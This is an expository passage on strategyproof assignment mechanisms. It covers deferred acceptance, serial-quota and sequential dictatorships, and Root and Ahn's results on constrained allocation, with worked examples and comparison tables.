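Deferred acceptance is bossy, since a student can change where others go by reporting different preferences, even when her own school stays the same. Duque-Rosas and colleagues show that she cannot, however, change who attends that school with her, a property they call local non-bossiness. Similarly, a student who remains unassigned cannot change who else is unassigned.

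To see why, suppose student 1 attends s under two reports. We can compare each report with one that puts s first, so we need only consider the case where she moves s to the top of her list.

The old assignment is still stable under the new report. Deferred acceptance selects the best stable assignment for the students, so those who move to another school are better off than before, and they take one another's seats in cycles. Duque-Rosas and colleagues show that if the set of students at s changed, one could find a cycle of swaps from the old assignment that creates no justified envy among students at any affected school. Under the old reports, someone must have had justified envy after these swaps, or deferred acceptance would have selected a better assignment. Only student 1 could be that person, since only her report has changed. But she attends s, which is an affected school, so she has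 no justified envy. The set of students at s therefore cannot have changed.

It follows that no group of students at the same school can misreport so that one of them gains and none of them loses. Deferred acceptance remains strategyproof if students care about their schoolmates, as long as they care about the school first. If even one student also cares about who attends other schools, there may be no mechanism that is both stable and strategyproof.

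#### Characterizations without stability

Some organisers may not want to take stability as a starting point, because it presupposes priorities. Lars Ehlers and Bettina Klaus characterized deferred acceptance without it in 2016 for schools with one seat each. Their theorem concerns mechanisms that work for any set of students, and it has four conditions:

- Individual rationality.
- Weak non-wastefulness: no student without a school prefers a school with a free seat to having none.
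- Population monotonicity: when some students leave, none of those who remain is worse off.
- Strategyproofness.

A mechanism meets these conditions if and only if it is deferred acceptance for some priorities. The priorities are part of the conclusion, so any mechanism that meets the conditions assigns seats as if each school ranked the students, even if its definition doesn't include priorities.

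When an object has more than one seat, a mechanism can meet all four conditions without being deferred acceptance for any fixed priorities. In an example from Ehlers and Klaus, school s has two seats and t has one. Both give students priority in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, except that s places student 4 above student 3 whenever students 1 and 2 both rank t first. Suppose student 1 wants only t and the others want only s. Students 2 and 3 then get s. If student 2 instead reports t first and s second, student 1 still gets t, but student 2 now shares s with student 4 instead of student 3.

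Duque-Rosas and colleagues add two conditions that restore the theorem for all capacities. The first, a weak form of local non-bossiness that ignores students without a school, rules out the example. The second concerns groups of students who all find the same single school acceptable and outnumber its seats by one. If the school admits student i but not student j from one such group, it must also admit i from any other such group that includes both and from which it admits j.

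When each school has one seat, both conditions hold automatically, because an assigned student has no schoolmates and the two groups would have to be the same pair. The full version of local non-bossiness, which also covers students without a school, can still fail.

Replacing strategyproofness with group strategyproofness makes the weak form of local non-bossiness redundant and leaves only the deferred acceptance mechanisms whose priorities have no Ergin cycle. Basteck reports a similar pair of results by Fuhito Kojima and Mihai Manea, who characterize deferred acceptance by non-wastefulness, population monotonicity and a weak form of monotonicity, under which the outcome may change only if no one is worse off. If full monotonicity replaces the weak form, only the efficient deferred acceptance mechanisms remain.

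### The theorems side by side

| Result for one copy of each object | With several copies |
|---|---|
| Swap test for strategyproofness | Holds for any capacities |
| Strategyproofness and non-bossiness together are equivalent to monotonicity and to group strategyproofness | Holds for any capacities |
| Svensson: strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral mechanisms are serial dictatorships | Neutrality may be impossible if capacities differ; the theorem fails if they are equal and above one, given enough agents |
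| Feng and Coreno: a fixed priority order leads to serial dictatorship | Holds if the mechanism must also be non-bossy |
| Feng and Coreno: pairwise tie-breaking leads to sequential dictatorship | Fails with four agents and two objects |
| Ma: top trading cycles is the only mechanism when agents own the objects | Fails if two agents own copies of the same object |
| Pycia and Ünver: trading cycles are the only group strategyproof and efficient mechanisms | Treating copies as separate objects misses some mechanisms |
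| Three agents: efficiency, equal treatment and strategyproofness leave only RSD | Holds for two objects with enough copies, for any number of agents; can fail with an outside option |
| Basteck: probabilistic monotonicity, efficiency and equal treatment leave only RSD | Holds for any capacities |
| Pycia and Troyan: obvious strategyproofness, efficiency and anonymity leave only RSD | Proved only for one copy |
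| Alcalde and Barberà: deferred acceptance is the only stable and strategyproof mechanism | Holds for any capacities if students may declare schools unacceptable |
| Ehlers and Klaus: deferred acceptance without assuming stability | Needs two more conditions |

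## Agents who receive several objects, and general feasibility constraints

An instructor may need three teaching assistants, and most students take several courses at once. In these problems a mechanism gives each agent a bundle of objects, and her ranking of single objects no longer determines her preferences over bundles. Two agents who both rank a above b above c may disagree about whether a alone is better than b and c together. The theorems differ mainly in which preferences over bundles they allow. As before, each object has one copy.

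### Serial-quota mechanisms

In a serial-quota mechanism, the organiser fixes an order of the agents and a quota for each agent without using their reports. Each agent in turn takes her favourite bundle from the remaining objects, up to her quota. Suppose three agents share six objects, and the value of a bundle is the sum of its objects' values.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
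| Agent 1 | 11 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

If the agents choose in the order 1, 2, 3 with quotas of 1, 2 and 3, agent 1 takes a, agent 2 takes b and c, and agent 3 gets d, e and f. Like serial dictatorship, the mechanism is strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral.

This allocation is not efficient, because agents 1 and 3 would both gain by swapping bundles. Agent 1 values a at 11 and the bundle d, e, f at 24, while agent 3 values them at 20 and 9. Quotas of 4, 1 and 1 give an efficient allocation. Agents 2 and 3 must then each keep at least one object in any reallocation that hurts no one, so agent 1 can have at most four, and she already has her favourite four. According to Babaioff and Manaker Morag, a serial-quota mechanism is Pareto efficient only if it assigns every object and no agent after the first has a quota above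 one. An organiser who wants efficiency must therefore give the first agent both the first choice and the largest bundle.

### Why picking in turns is manipulable

A more even-handed procedure lets the agents pick one object at a time, in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. With the values above and truthful reports, agent 1 takes a, agent 2 takes b and agent 3 takes c, and then they take d, e and f in the same order. Agent 2 gets b and e, which are worth 16 to her.

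Suppose agent 2 reports c as her favourite instead. She gets c in the first round, and agent 3 takes d. In the second round agent 1 takes e, and b is still available for agent 2 because both other agents rank it last. She now has b and c, worth 21. An agent who picks more than once can do better by first taking an object that others want, if nobody else wants her favourite.

Hosseini and Larson (2015), in *Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems*, prove that if some agent picks both before and after another agent, the mechanism cannot simultaneously be strategyproof, non-bossy and efficient among the assignments that give out the same number of objects. They also report that students have heavily manipulated the Draft mechanism for assigning courses, which draws an order at random and alternates between that order and its reverse.

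### What the characterizations assume about bundles

Pápai (2001), in *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments*, allows any strict preferences over bundles, as in her thesis, and again finds that only sequential dictatorships remain. Each agent in turn takes her favorite bundle from the objects left. Pápai assumes citizen sovereignty instead of Pareto efficiency. Citizen sovereignty means that every assignment is the outcome at some profile. The two conditions are equivalent here. If another possible assignment were better for someone and worse for no one than the outcome at some profile, all the agents could together submit the reports that lead to that assignment. Conversely, an efficient rule must choose any given assignment when every agent ranks her bundle in it first.

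Ehlers and Klaus (2003), in *Coalitional strategy-proof and resource-monotonic solutions for multiple assignment problems*, show that sequential dictatorships remain the only efficient and group strategyproof rules even when preferences are restricted to be separable and responsive. Roughly, this means that whether an object improves a bundle, and which of two objects improves it more, do not depend on the rest of the bundle.

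Ehlers and Klaus also show that only serial dictatorships remain if the rule must be resource-monotonic, meaning that a change in the available objects affects all agents in the same direction. Suppose agent 1 chooses first, and agent 2 chooses second if agent 1 takes a, while agent 3 does otherwise. Agent 1 wants only a, and the other two want only b. Without a, agent 3 gets b. When a is added, agent 1 takes it and agent 2 takes b, so agent 3 is worse off although more objects are available.

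Quotas can be part of the problem, as when each instructor must have exactly two assistants. Efficiency is then judged only against assignments that respect the quotas. In the earlier example, agent 1 could not trade a for d, e and f, because she may hold only one object. Hatfield's *Strategy-proof, efficient, and nonbossy quota allocations* (2009) studies quotas that agents must fill exactly, with responsive preferences. In this setting, the only strategyproof, efficient and non-bossy mechanisms are sequential dictatorships, and adding neutrality leaves only serial dictatorships.

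A mechanism can also set the quotas itself, and efficiency then depends on comparisons between bundles of different sizes. Pápai (2000), in *Strategyproof multiple assignment using quotas*, finds that the set of strategyproof, non-bossy, neutral and efficient mechanisms depends on how much agents value quantity. If agents prefer any larger bundle to any smaller one, the set consists of the serial-quota mechanisms that assign every object. An agent whose bundle shrank would be worse off, so a trade that hurts no one must leave every bundle the same size. If agents only prefer having an extra object to not having it, an agent may prefer three mediocre objects to one good one. In that case, only mechanisms with quotas like 4, 1 and 1 have all four properties.

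Hosseini and Larson allow any quotas but assume lexicographic preferences. An agent with such preferences prefers any bundle that contains her favourite object to any bundle that does not, and considers her second choice only when both bundles or neither contain her favourite. Agent 1 would not give up a for any number of other objects, so she would refuse the swap that made the example inefficient. Under these preferences, a mechanism is strategyproof, non-bossy, neutral and efficient among assignments of the same number of objects if and only if it is a serial-quota mechanism. Without neutrality, which agent chooses next may depend on what earlier agents took.

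### Dropping efficiency

Babaioff and Manaker Morag show that strategyproofness, non-bossiness and neutrality are enough. Their theorem covers any set of strict preferences under which having more objects never makes an agent worse off, provided the set includes all lexicographic preferences and stays the same when the objects are renamed. Additive values without ties are one example. The theorem also allows mechanisms that leave objects unused.

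The proof starts with lexicographic preferences and mechanisms that assign every object. Here the three properties imply Pareto efficiency, as they do when each agent gets one object. An argument using shared rankings leads to a serial-quota mechanism.

For other preferences, take any profile and let every agent switch to a lexicographic ranking that puts the objects in her assigned bundle first. The only bundles she now prefers to her own are those that contain it, and she already preferred those. By monotonicity, the assignment stays the same. Each agent receives exactly her quota at lexicographic profiles, so the quotas hold at every profile. A further argument shows that the agents also choose in the same order. For mechanisms that leave objects unused, Babaioff and Manaker Morag add a dummy agent who receives the leftovers whatever she reports.

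Each of the three conditions is necessary:

- Giving each agent in turn her worst bundle of a fixed size violates only strategyproofness.
- If agent 1's preferences decide which bundle every agent gets, the mechanism violates only non-bossiness.
- A fixed assignment that ignores the reports violates only neutrality.

| Theorem | Preferences over bundles | Quotas | Efficiency | Mechanisms that remain |
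|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pápai (2001) | Any strict | None | Every assignment possible | Sequential dictatorships |
| Ehlers and Klaus | Separable and responsive | None | Pareto | Sequential dictatorships |
| Hatfield | Responsive | Given, filled exactly | Pareto | Sequential dictatorships; serial if neutral |
| Pápai (2000) | Larger bundles always better | Chosen by the mechanism | Pareto | Serial-quota, if neutral |
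| Pápai (2000) | Extra objects always welcome | Chosen by the mechanism | Pareto | Serial-quota with at most one object for all but the first agent, if neutral |
| Hosseini and Larson | Lexicographic | Any | Among assignments of equally many objects | Sequential with quotas; serial-quota if neutral |
| Babaioff and Manaker Morag | Any suitable set that includes the lexicographic ones | Chosen by the mechanism | None | Serial-quota, if neutral |

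All these theorems also assume strategyproofness and non-bossiness, or the equivalent group strategyproofness.

*Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* fully describes the strategyproof mechanisms for two agents with additive values when every object must be assigned, without requiring neutrality. In these mechanisms, the agents pick from prescribed sets of bundles and may exchange certain bundles if both gain. If neutrality is also required, one agent picks a fixed number of objects and the other gets the rest.

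Babaioff and Manaker Morag's theorem also limits fairness. When everyone is truthful, picking in turns guarantees that nobody prefers another agent's bundle once a suitable object is removed from it. Few serial-quota mechanisms guarantee this. If an agent other than the last may take two objects, a later agent who cares about little besides those two will envy her even after one is removed. If the last agent gets three objects of nearly equal value, anyone with a single object will also envy her after one is removed. The guarantee therefore requires every quota to be at most one, except that the last agent's may be two. With three agents and six objects, a mechanism with the three properties must leave at least two objects unassigned to provide this guarantee, whereas picking in turns assigns all six.

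Another standard is the maximin share, the value an agent could secure by dividing the objects into as many bundles as there are agents and receiving the worst one. With n agents and m ≥ n + 2 objects, a strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral mechanism can guarantee each agent at most 1/⌊(m − n + 2)/2⌋ of this share, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With three agents and 100 objects, this bound is 1/49. Algorithms that are not strategyproof can guarantee more than three quarters of the share if agents report truthfully.

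### Random orders with quotas

An organiser can again restore some fairness by drawing the order at random. Random serial dictatorship with quotas assigns the first quota to the first agent drawn, the second quota to the second, and so on. Like RSD, it is strategyproof and treats equals equally, whatever the agents' preferences over bundles.

Hosseini and Larson give an example with three agents, four objects and quotas of 2, 1 and 1. An agent's probabilities add up to 4/3, the average quota.

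| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 ranks c, a, b, d | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 ranks a, c, d, b | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Agent 3 ranks c, b, d, a | 0 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

They prove that, for any quotas, no agent envies another if agents compare lotteries lexicographically, looking first at the chance of their favourite object and considering the next only if there is a tie. For the favourite, this holds because agent 1 takes c whenever she chooses before agent 3 and c is left, so agent 3 can be no more likely to get c than she is.

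This result depends heavily on the assumption about preferences. Agents 1 and 3 have the same chance of c, and agent 1 has the better chance of a, so she does not envy agent 3 under the lexicographic comparison. But if her values are additive and d is worth nothing to her, she prefers agent 3's probabilities whenever b is worth more than three quarters as much as a.

Probabilistic serial is much less appealing when agents receive several objects. Suppose two agents share four objects and each eats for two units of time. Agent 1 ranks a, b, c, d and agent 2 ranks b, c, a, d. If both are truthful, agent 1 eats all of a while agent 2 eats all of b, and they then share c and d. If agent 1 instead puts b first, they share b, agent 1 eats all of a while agent 2 eats all of c, and they share d. Agent 1 still gets a for certain and d with probability 1/2, but now has a 1/2 chance of b instead of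 c. She prefers b to c, so she gains under any additive values consistent with her ranking. No misreport can guarantee such a gain when each agent receives one object.

Hosseini and Larson (2019), in *Multiple Assignment Problems under Lexicographic Preferences*, report that the share of profiles at which someone can manipulate PS quickly approaches one as the number of objects exceeds the number of agents, even under lexicographic preferences. They also report that strategyproofness, equal treatment of equals and ordinal efficiency remain incompatible when agents receive several objects.

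### Arbitrary constraints with two agents

Capacities limit each object and quotas limit each agent, but some constraints apply to the assignment as a whole. For example, a university has to pair students as roommates, and a health service may need enough doctors in rural hospitals. Joseph Root and David Ahn treat all such problems together in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*. The organiser can specify any set of assignments as feasible, and agents care only about what they receive themselves.

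With two agents, let x be agent 1's favourite object and y agent 2's, ignoring objects that an agent can never receive. If the pair (x, y) is feasible, an efficient mechanism must choose it. In a local dictatorship, if the pair is not feasible, it determines which agent is the local dictator. That agent gets her favourite object, and the other gets the object she likes best among those compatible with it.

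Root and Ahn prove that a two-agent mechanism is strategyproof and Pareto efficient if and only if it is a local dictatorship in which any two infeasible pairs that give one of the agents the same object have the same local dictator.

Such a mechanism must be a local dictatorship. Suppose agent 1's favourite is a and agent 2's is b, but (a, b) is infeasible. Let agent 1's second choice be an object a′ compatible with b, and let agent 2's be an object b′ compatible with a. Efficiency then leaves only (a, b′) and (a′, b). Suppose the mechanism chooses (a, b′). If agent 2 reorders her lower choices, strategyproofness still denies her b. Agent 1 must then keep a, because otherwise (a′, b) would make agent 2 better off and agent 1 no worse off. By strategyproofness, agent 1 also keeps a when she reorders her lower choices. She therefore gets a whenever the two favourites are a and b.

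The extra property prevents an agent from gaining power by a false report. Suppose (a, b) and (a, c) are infeasible, and the local dictators are agent 1 for (a, b) and agent 2 for (a, c). If agent 1 wants a and agent 2 ranks b, c, d in that order, agent 2 gets d or worse. If she puts c first instead, she becomes the local dictator and gets c. When the property holds, an agent who has to give way cannot avoid it by changing her report. The other agent always keeps her favourite, and the agent who gives way gets the best object compatible with it by reporting truthfully.

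This makes it possible to count the mechanisms. Two infeasible pairs are linked if the same agent gets the same object in both. All the pairs in a linked group have the same local dictator, who can be either agent, so there are 2^Y mechanisms when there are Y groups.

| Problem for two agents | Infeasible pairs | Groups | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four objects with one copy each | The same object twice | 4 | 16 |
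| Vote between two alternatives | (a, b) and (b, a) | 2 | 4 |
| Vote among three or more alternatives | Any two different alternatives | 1 | 2 |
| Bundles of up to two objects | Any two overlapping bundles | 1 | 2 |

When each agent gets one object, the four infeasible pairs do not overlap, so the organiser can decide separately who has the stronger claim to each object. Ownership works this way in top trading cycles.

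Voting between two agents is an assignment problem in which both must receive the same "object", the elected alternative. With three alternatives, one can get from any infeasible pair to any other by changing one entry at a time, for example from (a, b) to (c, b) to (c, a), so a single agent is the dictator everywhere. This is the two-voter case of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which every strategyproof deterministic voting rule that can elect three or more alternatives is a dictatorship. With two alternatives, the organiser can also choose a default that wins unless both voters want the other one.

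Assigning bundles is more like voting than like assigning single objects. Two agents may both want bundles that contain x, or both want bundles that contain y. The bundle {x, y} overlaps with all of these, so it links the two conflicts. Allowing each agent a second object therefore removes every mechanism except the two dictatorships, which helps explain why the theorems on bundles repeatedly yield dictatorships.

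### More than two agents

For larger groups, Root and Ahn fix the reports of all agents but two. This leaves a two-agent mechanism, which they call a marginal mechanism, and its feasible pairs are those that the two agents can still bring about. For example, if agent 1 ranks a first in a serial dictatorship with order 1, 2, 3 and objects a, b and c, agents 2 and 3 can receive only b and c. Agent 2 is the local dictator if both want the same one.

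A mechanism is group strategyproof if and only if all its two-agent marginal mechanisms are local dictatorships with the property above. Checking pairs of agents is enough because group strategyproofness is equivalent to strategyproofness and non-bossiness together, and a violation of non-bossiness involves only the agent who changes her report and one other agent whose object changes. A group strategyproof mechanism is Pareto efficient if and only if it can produce every feasible assignment.

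This result gives a method for finding the mechanisms, whereas the result for two agents lists them. For voting, the method extends the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to any number of voters. Strategyproof voting rules are group strategyproof, because they give everyone the same outcome and so cannot be bossy. If two voters can together bring about three or more alternatives when the other ballots are fixed, one of them is the dictator and the other's ballot has no effect. Pairing the dictator with each remaining voter in turn shows that nobody else's ballot matters either. Such a pair must exist, because otherwise the rule would elect one alternative at some profile where everyone prefers another.

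In the roommates problem, the "objects" are the other students, and if student 1 gets student 3, student 3 must get student 1. Root and Ahn prove that the group strategyproof and efficient mechanisms are exactly the sequential dictatorships. Most of the proof rules out marginal mechanisms for two students that pair them whenever either wants to, or only when both do. With four students, one chooses her roommate and the other two have to live together. Her choice may separate two students who are each other's favourite, so no group strategyproof and efficient mechanism guarantees that two such students will share a room.

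The method also applies when each agent may receive up to k objects, with k at least 2. If agents may have any strict preferences over bundles, only sequential dictatorships are group strategyproof and efficient.

Some constraints allow far more mechanisms. Suppose a manager needs at least one worker on every task, and several workers may share a task. If the workers' favourite bundles leave some tasks undone, any one worker could take on the missing tasks. In each such case, a group strategyproof and efficient mechanism names one worker, who must choose a bundle that includes the missing tasks, and gives everyone else her favourite. Which worker is named can depend on what the others want, but she cannot shift the duty to someone else by changing her own report. Under such a mechanism, there may be no worker who is certain to get her favourite bundle.

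### A cap on two objects together

Suppose an economics department and a business school are each hiring one of four candidates, a, b, c and d. Candidates a and b are senior, and the budget allows only one senior appointment. Root and Ahn use this case to show how a cap on a group of objects changes which mechanisms are possible. The same constraint arises if two doctors choose among four posts and at least one doctor must take a rural post, c or d.

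Without the cap, there are 16 strategyproof and efficient mechanisms, because each of the four candidates can go to either employer when both want that candidate. The cap also makes (a, b) and (b, a) infeasible, which links (a, a) to (b, b). The infeasible pairs then form three groups: the four pairs of senior candidates, (c, c), and (d, d). This leaves 2³ = 8 mechanisms, each of which gives one employer priority for both senior candidates.

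A compromise that gives the department the claim to a and the school the claim to b would not be strategyproof. If the department wants a and the school wants b, only one of them can get its favourite.

- Suppose the department wins in that case. When both rank b first and the department ranks a second, the school gets b, and the cap forces the department to settle for c or d. By reporting a as its favourite, the department would get a.
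- Suppose the school wins instead. When both rank a first and the school ranks b second, the department gets a, and the school can get b by reporting it as its favourite.

The organiser can still balance the claims by giving the department priority for the senior candidates and the school priority for both junior ones. If there were two equally good copies of each junior candidate, as there might be with rural posts, (c, c) and (d, d) would be feasible. Only the senior pairs would then conflict, and the organiser would only have to decide who has priority under the cap.

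With more agents, the organiser can always use a sequential dictatorship, as long as each agent chooses only among objects that leave a feasible assignment for the rest. Other mechanisms exist if the infeasible pairs for some two agents form more than one group. The organiser can run one of the two-agent mechanisms for them and let everyone else choose in turn. For example, suppose a third employer and a fifth candidate, e, who is junior, join the market. The department and the school choose as before, and the third employer then takes the best candidate the cap allows. If the department has hired a, the third employer cannot hire b, even if b is its favourite and no one else has hired her.
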